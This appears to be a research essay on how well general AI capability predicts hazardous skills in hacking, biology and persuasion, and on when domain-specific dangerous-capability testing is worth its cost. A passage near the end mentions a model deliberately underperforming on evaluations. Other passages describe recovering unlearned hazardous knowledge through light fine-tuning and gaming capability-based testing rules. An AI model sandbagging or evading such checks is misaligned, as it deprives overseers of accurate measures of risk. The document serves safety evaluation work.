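OpenAI's and Anthropic's models depart in the same direction, so a peculiarity of one company's training probably doesn't fully explain the pattern. A more plausible explanation is agentic programming, in which both companies have invested heavily. In Pimpale and colleagues' data, skill at fixing ordinary bugs predicted hacking scores much better than a general rating did. The general index also includes mathematics and visual puzzles, so a model that is especially good at programming could score higher on cyber tests than its index predicts without any special skill at hacking.

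Scores on one test, CyScenarioBench, are about what general capability would predict. The test comes from the security company Irregular and requires complete attacks. Gemini 3 Pro (general index 153.1) scored 0%, Claude Opus 4.8 (157.7) scored 16.6% and Mythos 5 (162.5) scored 36.7%. A logistic curve through the two higher scores has a slope of about 0.23, close to the 0.21 of the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI. The curve predicts 6.5% for Gemini 3 Pro, not far from its actual score. Three models are too few to be conclusive, but Mythos 5's score on this test doesn't require a separate explanation.

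### The pace of cyber progress

The rescaling hides long-run trends, so comparing the growth of cyber skill and general capability requires another measure. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, measures a model's time horizon on cyber tasks, which is how long a task would take a human expert if the model succeeds at it 80% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon was 16 minutes.

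In November 2025, AISI estimated that the leading models' horizon was doubling every 8 months, or growing almost threefold per year. By February 2026, its estimate for the period since late 2024 was a doubling every 4.7 months, or almost sixfold growth per year, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* Leaving out any one model keeps the 4.7-month estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

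Software skills grew at a similar pace. Results from METR, a research non-profit, imply that the horizon for software tasks has doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024. General capability also grew at about this rate, as far as it can be converted to the same scale. Epoch AI found that a gain of five points on the general index roughly matched one doubling of METR's horizon. The leading models have gained 14 points a year, which is equivalent to a doubling every 4.3 months. Until early 2026, cyber skill therefore seems to have kept pace with general capability.

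Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then went well above AISI's trend, as they did above Epoch AI's. AISI can't tell how far, because its tests are too easy. Only six of its tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, even under a tight limit on how much text it could process. Without that limit, success rates are so high that AISI can't calculate a horizon.

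Mythos Preview still scores higher than GPT-5.5 on AISI's simulated networks. It completed "The Last Ones", a 32-step attack on a company network, in 6 of 10 attempts, while GPT-5.5 did so in 3 of 10. Mythos Preview also completed "Cooling Tower", which no model had done before, in 3 of 10 attempts. These Mythos Preview results are for a newer version than the one in AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, so a model's hazardous-task score can rise noticeably without a new release.

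GLM-5.2, a lower-ranked model from the Chinese company Z.ai, shows a smaller departure. AISI found that it performed about as well on 70 cyber tasks as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, although its general index is 152.0 and theirs are 155.0 and 156.2. It therefore performs on cyber tasks like a model with about three months' more general progress.

Hazardous skills can thus depart from general capability by a few months without any announced effort, and such departures are probably common. Nobody seems to have counted them across a representative set of models, and Mythos Preview attracted attention because it was exceptional. None of these cases involves a generally weak model that hacks as well as the leading ones. Departures that large have required deliberate training, and in the clearest examples the hazardous skill is weaker than general capability would predict.

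### Removing a hazardous skill

Removing a skill from a model tests separability more directly than comparing different models, because nearly everything else stays the same. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced WMDP and an unlearning method meant to remove the hazardous knowledge it covers. The method trains a model so that hazardous text produces meaningless internal activity, while ordinary text produces nearly the same activity as before.

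| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP cyber | MMLU (general knowledge) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7% | 44.0% | 58.1% |
| Zephyr-7B after unlearning | 31.2% | 28.2% | 57.1% |
| Yi-34B | 75.3% | 49.7% | 72.6% |
| Yi-34B after unlearning | 30.7% | 29.0% | 70.6% |

Random guessing scores 25%, so both models lost most of their knowledge of hazardous biology but only one or two points on general knowledge. WMDP biology scores correlate closely with general capability across models, but a developer can still lower the biology score of a single model with little loss of general knowledge. The removal was imprecise, though, and Zephyr-7B also lost basic, non-hazardous knowledge of virology and computer security.

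Unlearning was also fragile. Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, recovered most of the hazardous knowledge by fine-tuning the model on just ten unrelated examples. Unlearning had mainly blocked access to knowledge that remained in the model. A low hazardous-task score after unlearning is therefore weak evidence of what the model could do if someone else trained it further.

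Keeping the material out of the training data from the start works better. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some of them on data without text about biological threats. They flagged documents containing suspicious terms, then used a classifier to choose which of those to discard. The filtered models did badly on questions about biological threats but showed no loss on unrelated tests.

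The filtered models also resisted relearning the removed material during up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens (word fragments) of text about biological threats, over ten times as much as models with safeguards added after training. However, they could still use hazardous information that appeared in the prompt, for example through a search tool. Filtering therefore separated stored hazardous knowledge from general capability, but not the ability to use that knowledge when the prompt contains it. These models were small, and the study doesn't show whether a leading model could infer the missing knowledge from ordinary biology.

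Hacking skill is harder to remove because it overlaps so much with programming. In October 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot said it had reduced the hacking ability of its new model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) links the move to growing fears of AI-powered cyberattacks. Moonshot planned to publish the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, which would let anyone run or retrain it. According to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026), removing cyberattack material from the training data lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. Its predecessor, Kimi K3, scored 33%.

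The model's failure rate doubled, from 9.5% to 19%, but it kept 48 of the 57.5 percentage points it had gained over Kimi K3, so those points came from some other part of its training. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), the new model has the same base as Kimi K3 and differs mainly in its later training, which covered hundreds of kinds of task at once. This broad training seems to have produced most of the hacking skill, much as Anthropic said of Mythos Preview.

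Moonshot's own figures suggest that any loss of general capability was small enough for the model to improve overall. Maier notes that most of the launch announcement is a list of benchmark gains. Estimating the loss precisely would require ordinary benchmark scores for the model with and without the cyberattack material. Nobody appears to have published a test of whether further training restores the lost skill, although the weights became public in November 2026 and anyone with enough computing power could try.

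Anthropic tried something similar with Opus 4.7. Its launch announcement says that Anthropic experimented during training with ways to reduce cyber capabilities more than other capabilities, but doesn't give the size of the effect. Opus 4.7 scores one point higher than Opus 4.6 on the general index.

### Adding a hazardous skill

The reverse intervention is to train a model further in one domain. Two models from the six-model example show the effect. Meta made CodeLlama-70B by training Llama-2-70B further on code, which raised its programming score from 30% to 55% and lowered its general knowledge score from 70% to 60%. Its value on the first component barely changed, so a general capability score would have been nearly the same for both models despite the large difference in programming.

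Before publishing the weights of gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI tested how far such training could raise the model's hazardous skills. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), Wallace, Watkins and colleagues trained it as a well-equipped attacker might, on biological-threat tasks with web access and on hacking exercises in which it could run code. The trained model still did worse in both domains than o3, which OpenAI had released less than four months before gpt-oss-120b. It may have slightly advanced the biological capability available from models with public weights.

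Epoch AI's general index is 140.7 for the ordinary version of gpt-oss-120b and 147.1 for o3. Specialised training therefore did not make up for a general gap of about 6 points, or five to six months of progress. Only one team and one model were involved, so more data or a better method might have closed the gap. The result still suggests that skill at hazardous tasks with many steps is harder to train separately from general capability than programming skill was in 2024, perhaps because these tasks depend more on general skills such as planning and recovering from errors.

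A product for specialists doesn't always have specialised skills. Mythos 5 is for users in sensitive fields and Fable 5 is for everyone, but they are the same model, so any difference between their scores on hacking tasks would mostly come from Fable 5's safeguards.

Models built for one kind of data can have potentially hazardous skills but no meaningful score on the general factor. Genome language models, for example, learn from DNA sequences instead of ordinary text, so they can't take a general knowledge exam. King, Driscoll and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Design of Novel Bacteriophages with Genome Language Models*, trained two such models further on one family of viruses that infect bacteria and used them to write new virus genomes. Sixteen of the designs produced working viruses. These viruses don't infect people, but designing them takes an advanced skill in biology that could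 be hazardous. Forecasts based on the general factor therefore apply only to general-purpose models.

### Persuasion

Persuasion tasks differ from biology and hacking tasks because their score is the change in people's opinions. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 language models discuss 707 political issues with nearly 77,000 people in Britain. They measured how far each model moved people's views and compared the effects of model size, further training, prompting and personalisation.

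A model's size affected its persuasiveness less than its training did. Among models that received the same further training, using ten times as much computing power to build the model increased persuasion by about 1.6 percentage points. The August 2024 and March 2025 versions of GPT-4o, which are presumably about the same size, differed by 3.5 points. Training specifically for persuasion increased persuasion by up to 51%, and the best prompting strategy, which told the model to provide as much information as possible, increased it by up to 27%.

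Hackenburg and colleagues trained a model to predict which of several possible replies from Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, would be most persuasive, and sent that reply each time. With this addition, Llama was about as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, though its general index is 115 and GPT-4o's is 129. This inexpensive method made up for a general gap more than twice the one that OpenAI's specialised training failed to close in biology and hacking.

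One possible reason is that persuasion needs only a moderate level of general ability. *Scaling Language Model Size Yields Diminishing Returns for Single-Message Political Persuasion* (Hackenburg et al., 2025), an earlier experiment with single written messages, found that larger models were more persuasive mainly because they stayed on topic and wrote coherently. The leading models already did both almost perfectly, so increasing their size further could do little to improve either.

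Neither experiment used the general capability factor itself. Computing power is only a proxy for it, and the ordinary training that separates two versions of GPT-4o may have improved general capability as well as persuasiveness. The training and prompts aimed at persuasion are better evidence of a separate skill, because they made the models more persuasive but their factual claims less accurate, and many general benchmarks reward accuracy.

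## Do test scores predict what people can do with a model?

High scores on biology tests have poorly predicted how much a model helps people in the laboratory. By mid-2025, the best models outscored most expert virologists on written questions about laboratory problems. In the largest laboratory trial so far, novices with such models finished the work no more often than novices with only the internet.

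Scores on two tests can correlate closely without either predicting harm, because both tests may measure the same part of a task. Suppose a project requires a plan, materials and laboratory work, and a novice with the internet manages these 80%, 50% and 10% of the time. If the three are independent, the novice completes the whole project 4% of the time. With a perfect plan from a model, this rises only to 5%. A general science exam and a hazardous biology exam might both measure planning, so their scores could correlate almost perfectly across models, but researchers couldn't tell from either score that laboratory work is the main obstacle. They would have to compare people who have a model with people who don't.

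### Trials on a computer

The research institute RAND published an early comparison of this kind in 2024. In this red-team exercise, teams played attackers and planned a biological attack using either the internet alone or the internet and a language model. Plans made with a model were about as viable as plans made without one. RAND didn't name the models, so outsiders can't compare the result with the models' test scores.

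*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), a larger study, found substantial uplift. It tested 57 people with little or no experience of complex experiments on eight sets of biology problems. Ten participants from fields such as English and philosophy answered written questions, alternating between internet access alone and internet access with models. The other 47 had scientific backgrounds and could program, and most did a single coding task under one of the two conditions. Participants had up to 13 hours for some tasks. The available models included o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Claude Opus 4 was added partway through.

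Access to models raised accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%, roughly three and a half times as high. Zhang and colleagues describe this as 4.16 times more accurate, but 4.16 is an odds ratio, which compares the ratio of successes to failures in the two groups. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices with models scored 28%, compared with 5% for novices without them and 22% for experts.

The models' own scores correctly suggested that uplift would be large, but predicted its size poorly. On a test of molecular biology, the best model scored 49% by itself, while novices using models scored only 25%. On Humanity's Last Exam, a common general benchmark, novices using models scored 28%, higher than both the average model (11%) and the best one (21%). This exception is hard to interpret because a few participants found some of the questions posted online.

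The bigger problem is that the study's outcome is itself a test score. A novice who copied every answer from a model would get the model's score, and any gain over novices without a model would count as uplift. The study shows that novices can get useful answers out of models, but not that those answers would work in a laboratory.

### The laboratory trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this directly. Active Site, a non-profit that studies AI in biology, recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use models and the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. Participants worked without guidance in a fully equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The main outcome was whether they completed three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA, and producing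 a virus that laboratories use to carry genes into cells. The staff judging the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

The models came from the same generation as those in the computer study. They included o3, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Opus 4, with GPT-5 added for about the last two weeks, and the developers' safety classifiers were off. These were also leading models on general tests. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, o3 scores 147.1 and GPT-5 scores 150.

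| | Computer tasks | Laboratory tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 57 | 153 |
| Outcome | Correct answers | Completion of all three core tasks |
| Internet only | about 5% | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
| Internet and models | just over 17% | 5.2% (4 of 77) |
| Odds ratio | 4.16 | 0.78 |
| 95% interval | 2.63 to 6.87 | about 0.2 to 3.0 |

If the odds ratio from the computer tasks had been the same in the laboratory, about 23% of the group with models would have finished, or 17 people instead of the four who did. The laboratory result is hard to reconcile with an effect that large, but it doesn't rule out the lower end of the computer study's range or show that models were useless. So few people finished in either group that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

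Other results point to a modest benefit. In the cell culture task, 69% of those with models succeeded, compared with 55% of those without, and the group with models succeeded about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues also divided the later tasks into 22 steps, and the group with models had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. In an analysis not planned in advance, they pooled the tasks and estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.7 to 2.6.

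These results surprised people who knew the field. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 forecasters and experts to predict the outcome. The median prediction was that 12% of novices would finish with the internet alone and 27% with models. The virologists were furthest off, at 30% and 40%. Much of their error was therefore about how well novices would do without a model, which no test of a model could have measured.

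### Why high scores did not carry over

One explanation is that the novices lacked tacit knowledge, such as how to handle cells without contaminating them. Both groups in the trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, which fits the idea that people learn more from watching a technique than from reading about it.

Researchers disagree about how long such skills take to learn. Jia, Bostock and Mak argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that critics lump easy skills together with hard ones. They estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques within weeks, even without supervision, but that diagnosing an unfamiliar failure takes years of experience. The trial partly supports both sides. More than half of the internet-only group learned to keep human cells alive, which specialists had expected to be difficult, but very few people in either group completed all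 three core tasks.

Wrong advice was also a large part of the problem. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, by Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, re-examines the participants' laboratory notebooks and their conversations with the models. It focuses on choosing the right materials and method, a step in the DNA task that requires no manual skill. The original analysis had counted 56 people in the model group as choosing correctly because their orders included the right materials. Many had also ordered the wrong ones, and the notebooks show that only 29 used a combination that could have worked. Twelve of those 29 succeeded, so the success rate for the hands-on part could be as high as 41%, instead of the 21% implied by the original count. The 29 may have been more able than the rest, so 41% is probably too high for novices in general.

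This is a problem for domain-specific benchmarks as well as general ones. Hong and colleagues chose the models partly for their scores on a test of planning this kind of DNA work. Experts write the questions on such tests and state the relevant details precisely, whereas novices leave details out and may not notice a bad answer. Rodriguez and colleagues found that the mid-2025 models handled poor prompts much worse than 2026 models do. A benchmark on the right subject can therefore still be a poor predictor of what a novice will get from the model.

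### What company evaluations measure

Most of the evidence that companies publish about biological risk comes from tests rather than trials. In June 2025, Epoch AI examined the biological risk evaluations of eight developers. Automatically graded question-and-answer benchmarks made up about 40% of Anthropic's evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Four of the eight developers (xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek) had apparently published nothing on whether they tested for biological risk.

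Epoch AI argues that a low score on these benchmarks is good evidence that a model adds little risk, because a model that can't answer textbook questions is unlikely to guide anyone through an experiment. It considers a high score ambiguous, since the model may still be unable to give that guidance. Benchmarks were therefore most useful while models did badly on them, and most of the public ones are now close to saturated. Some also test an artificial problem. In one popular test, the model has to find errors that the designers inserted into published laboratory instructions, although a real user could look up the correct version.

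Companies run their own uplift trials, but they disclose too little for outsiders to interpret them. In a trial of Claude Opus 4, Anthropic's threshold for serious concern was a fivefold improvement over people with only the internet. Those people scored 25%, which put the threshold at 125%, and Anthropic didn't say whether scores could exceed 100%. The trial was text-based, so it couldn't measure manual skill. Epoch AI found that company evaluations hardly covered access to laboratories and equipment.

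Epoch AI still thought Anthropic was right to add safeguards to Claude Opus 4, because the tests made serious uplift plausible and nothing ruled it out. The case for taking high scores seriously is strongest for troubleshooting. According to METR (2026), whose staff helped run the laboratory trial, o3 outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. People who get stuck in a laboratory need this kind of help, and a novice who learns to ask for it could benefit more than the trial's participants did. For example, two in five participants with access to models never uploaded a picture of their work.

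The trial is also out of date. Four leading models came out while it was running, and its results appeared six months after it ended. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that held participants back. No public laboratory trial with novices appears to have tested those newer models, so the 2025 result offers little reassurance about them. METR proposes running such trials about twice a year to check what benchmark scores mean, while still using benchmarks for each release in between. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, less than the $2.9 million estimated for one leading biology benchmark, but it also took a team of four more than a year.

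Even a well-measured uplift doesn't measure harm. Parry and colleagues asked their forecasters for the probability that people would cause a disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose, that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion in damage. The median answer was 0.3%. The median rose to 0.7% when the forecasters imagined a future trial in which 25% of novices succeeded with models and 5% without. So a fivefold uplift in the laboratory would only about double their estimate of the risk, presumably because so much else has to happen before an outbreak. These forecasts are judgements about an event with so few precedents that nobody can check them against a record of outcomes.

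### Real outcomes in cyber

Hacking tests are closer to the real task, because the target is software in both cases. An exploit that works on a test copy of a browser will often work on the same version elsewhere, and the attacker needs no laboratory. The main difference is that practice networks often lack staff who would notice and stop an intrusion, so a model that takes over a simulated company might fail against a well-defended real one.

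Vulnerability reports provide an outside check that biology lacks. When someone reports a weakness in a program, its maintainers examine the real code and confirm or reject the report. The maintainers had no part in designing the model's tests, and a model that is good only at test exercises will produce few confirmed reports.

The number of reports is a crude measure of skill, though, because it also rises with the amount of searching. Reports surged after the release of Claude Mythos Preview, for example, but there was also much more searching. Results from heavily searched code such as curl, where the model found only one minor weakness, are more informative because the easy weaknesses are already gone. A better measure of skill would be the number of confirmed weaknesses found per hour of searching in code that earlier models had already examined.

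Finding a weakness is also only an early step toward harming anyone, and many of the people who report weaknesses are defenders. Records of actual attacks are more direct evidence of harm. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes growing evidence that criminals and state-linked groups use AI in cyber operations. Much of this evidence comes from AI companies' own security analyses, which can cover only the misuse those companies detect.

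### Assessments that could add information

Neither of the 2026 biology studies can show whether higher-scoring models give more uplift. Participants could switch freely between models, so each study gives one result for a whole generation of models. METR's account of the laboratory trial suggests that the trial is also informative about other threats, partly because benchmark scores correlate across domains. But correlated scores don't imply correlated uplift, because uplift also depends on what people in each domain can already do without a model.

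A trial could test whether scores predict what people can do with a model by randomly assigning people to models with different general capability and different biology scores. METR says that adding another model to a trial is straightforward once the participants are in place. But so few novices finish that the trial would have to be large. Detecting a rise in completion from 5% to 10% would take roughly 430 people per model, assuming the usual 80% chance of detection. Recording how far each person gets would take fewer people, and the models' benefit in 2025 was also most consistent on that measure.

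Researchers could use the conversations from the 2025 trial to build a cheaper test. They could give each new model the novices' questions, keeping the vague wording, and grade whether its advice would have worked. This would still be a test of text, but the notebooks record what people did with earlier advice and whether they succeeded, and ordinary benchmarks lack that connection to outcomes. Researchers could also run the test often enough to keep up with new releases.

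Laboratory results can show what a model contributes when manual skill isn't the obstacle. In Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design*, two outside companies made and tested proteins that Claude models had designed to attach to 15 targets, and the designs worked for 14 of them. Liu and colleagues' robot experiment was a smaller test of this kind. Benchmarks such as *BenchBench-Cloning* (2026) grade plans for DNA work without checking whether they improve laboratory results. Physical tests are especially relevant to trained scientists, who can already do the manual work. To measure uplift for them, researchers would also need results from similar scientists working without the model.

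Access to materials and equipment remains largely unmeasured. Hong and colleagues gave every participant a stocked laboratory, which someone acting alone would have to find or build. A model might help them do so, but success would also depend on which checks suppliers make and who notices the attempt, which no test of the model alone can measure.

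## What would a small residual mean for domain-specific testing?

A domain-specific test is worth running when its result could change what a developer does. A small residual makes such a change less likely, because general capability already predicts most of the result. How much less likely depends on how close the model is to the level at which the developer would act.

### The chance that a model is above the threshold

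Suppose a developer adds safeguards to any model whose hazardous-task score exceeds a danger threshold. Based on its general capability, a new model is predicted to score 0.5 standard deviations below that threshold. If hazardous-task scores correlate with general capability at 0.87, the typical prediction error is 0.49 standard deviations, so the threshold is about one typical error above the prediction. If the errors follow a bell curve, the model has about a 15% chance of scoring above the threshold. With a correlation of 0.98, the typical error falls to 0.20 standard deviations and the chance to about 0.6%.

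The distance to the threshold matters just as much. If the predicted score is 1.5 standard deviations below the threshold, the chance that the actual score reaches it is about 0.1%, even with a correlation of 0.87. This figure is less certain than the others because it depends on how often very large errors occur. If the errors follow a Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, which has fatter tails than a normal distribution, the chance is about 0.7%.

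The contrast between 0.87 and 0.98 can also mislead, because a correlation depends on the range of models in the sample. Measuring the error in months of progress avoids this. An error of four months means that a model's hazardous skill is typically four months ahead of or behind what its general capability predicts. The same error can produce either correlation:

| | Narrow range of models | Wide range of models |
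|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of general capability | 7 months | 20 months |
| Typical prediction error | 4 months | 4 months |
| Correlation | 0.87 | 0.98 |
| Half a standard deviation of hazardous-task scores | 4 months | 10 months |
| Chance of being above the threshold when predicted half a standard deviation below | about 15% | about 0.6% |

The predictions are equally accurate in both groups, and the chance is lower in the second only because half a standard deviation there is ten months instead of four. In either group, a model predicted to fall just over four months below the threshold has about a 15% chance of being above it. A developer therefore learns more from the prediction error in months among current models than from the share of variance explained. Four months is a long time at the current pace, since Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 within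 three months.

### When a test is worth its cost

Doctors face a similar decision when they can treat a patient, do nothing or order a test first. A test is useless if the doctor would treat the patient whatever the result. *The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) derives two thresholds for the probability of disease. The doctor should withhold treatment without testing below the lower threshold, treat without testing above the higher one, and test only in between.

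For an AI model, the treatment is a set of safeguards. Suppose that safeguards cost $10 million in engineering and lost business, and that releasing a dangerous model without them causes $200 million of harm on average. A test costs $200,000, catches 90% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones. For a model with a 15% chance of being dangerous, the expected costs are:

- $30 million to release it without safeguards (15% of $200 million)
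- $10 million to add safeguards without testing
- $5.4 million to test it and add safeguards only if it fails

The test saves $4.6 million compared with the next best choice. With these costs, testing is worthwhile when the chance of danger is between 0.7% and 31%. If the harm were $20 billion, the range would be 0.007% to 0.44%, and the best choices would change:

| Chance that the model is dangerous | Harm of $200 million | Harm of $20 billion |
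|---|---|---|
| 15% | Test | Add safeguards |
| 0.6% | Release without testing | Add safeguards |
| 0.1% | Release without testing | Test |

When the possible harm is extreme, domain-specific testing is most useful for models that are probably safe, since models nearer the threshold should get safeguards with or without a test. A small residual is therefore a weak reason to skip testing for catastrophic risks. Even a one-in-a-thousand chance that a model is dangerous can justify testing it.

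The calculation treats the test as pass or fail, and Mungan's *The Undertesting Bias in Clinical Decision Making* shows that this simplification leads to too little testing. Many tests give a graded result, so the tester can choose a stricter pass mark when the stakes or the prior probability of danger is higher. In the example, a stricter mark on the same test might catch 99% of dangerous models while flagging 41% of safe ones. With $20 billion at stake and a 0.6% chance of danger, testing would then cost about $5.5 million, compared with $10 million for adding safeguards without testing.

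The 90% detection rate is also a simplification. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (2024) models the detection rate of a set of tests as a function of the level of danger they test for, so 90% may not hold at every level. The example also assumes that passing the threshold means real danger, but the 2025 laboratory trial gives reason to doubt that test scores are a good measure of real danger.

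### The precedent from job selection

Employers have long had to decide whether tests of specific abilities are worth adding to a test of general ability. In *Predicting Job Performance: Not Much More Than g* (1994), Malcolm Ree, James Earles and Mark Teachout studied seven US Air Force jobs and found that specific abilities added little to predictions based on g, psychologists' symbol for the general factor. In related Air Force research on about 78,000 recruits at 89 technical training schools, adding nine specific abilities raised the share of variance explained by only about 2 percentage points on average.

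Later researchers challenged the conclusion on several grounds. Kell and Lang (2017), in *Specific Abilities in the Workplace*, point out that the usual analysis enters general ability first, which attributes to it all the variance it shares with the specific abilities. In a meta-analysis of a German intelligence test, this approach found that general ability explained 19% of the variance in job performance and the specific abilities added 4.4 percentage points. A method that divides the shared variance among the abilities ranked verbal comprehension above general ability. Kell and Lang consider both methods legitimate, and recommend entering general ability first when an employer already measures it. AI developers almost always have general scores already, so the small increment from the first method is the relevant figure for them.

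The choice of outcome also matters. Murphy (2017), in *What Can We Learn from “Not Much More than g”?*, argues that the early studies mostly predicted broad outcomes such as overall job performance, which favour broad measures. Growing a virus is a much narrower outcome, so a test matched to it might add more to the prediction. The evidence on matching is mixed, though. Nye, Ma and Wee (2022), in *Cognitive Ability and Job Performance*, combined many studies and found that abilities predicted performance no better when they matched the job's tasks.

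Nye and colleagues did find large gains when they included a wider set of abilities. Earlier studies had mostly used tests of verbal and quantitative ability, which correlate so strongly with general ability that they could add little to its predictions. With the wider set, the variance explained rose by 16 percentage points for task performance and 33 for training. These gains may be overestimated because the analysis combines correlations from different studies. The weight on general ability also turned negative once the specific abilities were in the equation, which suggests that the separate estimates are unstable.

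The same problem of test selection affects hazardous-task scores. A multiple-choice test of hazardous chemistry closely resembles an ordinary science exam, so it can add little information beyond a general capability score. A practical task can add more, so a small residual on the multiple-choice test would not show that practical testing is unnecessary.

Employers also hire many people, so their prediction errors partly cancel out: if one employee does worse than predicted, another may do better. Safety testers do not get this benefit, because a model that is less dangerous than predicted does not offset one that is more dangerous.

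### The case for relying on general capability

General scores give earlier warning than most dangerous-capability tests. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report from an industry body of leading AI developers, describes how developers can track a model's benchmark scores and perplexity (a measure of how well it predicts text) during training. Some developers screen even earlier, based on the amount of computation they plan to use for training. Forecasts can extend further ahead still, because the method Pimpale and colleagues used for agentic tasks needs only the release dates and Elo ratings of existing models. General scores also require less testing, because the same results can be used for every domain.

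General scores can also be less noisy than hazardous-capability tests because they average over thousands of questions. A hacking test with 40 exercises, such as Cybench, has a typical error of about 8 percentage points from luck if a model has an even chance at each exercise and tries it once. In some cases, a general score could measure a hazardous skill better than a test of that skill does. Suppose a hazardous test has a reliability of 0.50 and correlates with the general score at 0.60. Noise in the test lowers the observed correlation, and dividing 0.60 by the square root of 0.50 gives a correlation of 0.85 between the general score and the underlying hazardous skill. The hazardous test correlates with that skill at only 0.71.

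Ren and colleagues note that the mathematics sections of the SAT and ACT, two American college entrance exams that measure similar things, correlate at 0.815. The biosecurity part of WMDP had a rank correlation of 0.875 with general capability. Many colleges accept either exam, so a developer might reasonably use a general capability score in place of a written test of hazardous biology. But the wide range of models in the sample inflated the WMDP figure, and misjudging a dangerous model does much more damage than misjudging a college applicant.

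A general score's most distinctive advantage is that it covers hazards nobody has written a test for. If an unforeseen hazard depends on planning, programming and recovering from errors, a jump in general capability may be the only warning. But the jump wouldn't show what the hazard was or how capable a model had to be to cause it.

### Finding the level at which a hazard begins

Even a perfect correlation wouldn't show how much general capability a hazard requires. To find that out, developers need hazardous-task scores from models at different general levels. For example, on CyScenarioBench, a test of complete cyberattacks, a logistic curve through the scores of Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Mythos 5 reaches 50% at a general index of about 165. If 50% were the danger threshold, models would reach it about 2.5 points above Mythos 5, or roughly two months later at the recent pace of 14 points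 a year. This estimate is rough because it uses only two models.

The danger level also changes as tools improve. Better tools raised one model's score on SWE-bench Verified from 33% to 62%. An equivalent improvement in hacking tools, measured along the logistic curve, would lower the danger level on CyScenarioBench from 165 to about 160. Models would reach it four to five months sooner, even with no change in their general capability. For this reason, the Frontier Model Forum suggests that developers treat an assessment as valid only for a limited time.

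Some hazards may not rise smoothly with general capability. Jo and Wilson describe psychometric models in which a person can solve a problem only after mastering every skill it requires. In a general index, by contrast, strong mathematics can make up for weak laboratory knowledge. If a hazard requires every skill, it could appear suddenly when models acquire the last one, even if their general index has barely changed. Only a test of the missing skill would show that this was about to happen.

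Domain tests are also the only way to check whether a developer has removed a hazardous skill, because a successful removal leaves general capability nearly unchanged. Kimi K3.1 Pro's general index, for example, couldn't show how much hacking ability Moonshot had removed. A general index also can't show how well safeguards block harmful requests.

Specialised models are another gap. The Frontier Model Forum says that some developers exempt models trained with less than a certain amount of computation, unless they have specialised capabilities, as models trained mainly on biological sequences do. It also recommends thorough testing of any new ability that could help with laboratory work, such as handling a new type of input, even when the model is behind the leaders on general benchmarks.

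Predictions can go out of date as training methods change, and a testing rule that relies on them can speed this up. Suppose a low general index meant lighter testing. A developer could then leave out mathematics training that raises the index but does little for hacking. The model would be just as good at hacking, but its predicted hacking score would be too low. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become less reliable once people aim at it. Developers who train heavily for popular benchmarks cause the opposite error, a predicted score that is too high, which is safer because it leads to unnecessary tests rather than missed hazards. Regular domain tests would expose both errors by showing that the residuals were no longer centred on zero.

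### Surprising residuals

A large residual can come from a problem with the test rather than from the model's capability. Suppose a model is predicted to score 67%, with a typical error of 10 points, but scores 40%, which is 2.7 typical errors too low. If the model refused 35% of the questions and got 62% of the rest right, refusals probably explain the gap, because 62% is only 5 points below the prediction. If it refused nothing, the next possibility to check is weak elicitation, and testers can try better prompts and tools. The Frontier Model Forum also lists deliberate underperformance by the model as a possible reason for an unexpectedly low score, and says that such scores may warrant more thorough testing.

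An unexpectedly high score also needs checking. The model may have seen the questions in training, or its developer may have trained it specifically for that domain. If the model also scores unexpectedly high on a second test in a different format, the skill is probably real.

By chance alone, about 5% of residuals exceed twice the typical error in either direction, so a tester who runs three hazardous tests on each of 20 models should expect about three such results. Repeating the test is a simple first step. If the large residual persists and has no other explanation, the best estimate of the model's skill usually lies between the prediction and the score. With the noise levels in the original example, a model that was predicted to score 67% but scored 80% has an estimated true score of about 75%.

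A residual can be small even when the tests understate a model's capabilities. If poor elicitation lowers the model's scores on both general and dangerous-capability tests, the predicted dangerous-capability score falls along with the actual one.

### Which models to test

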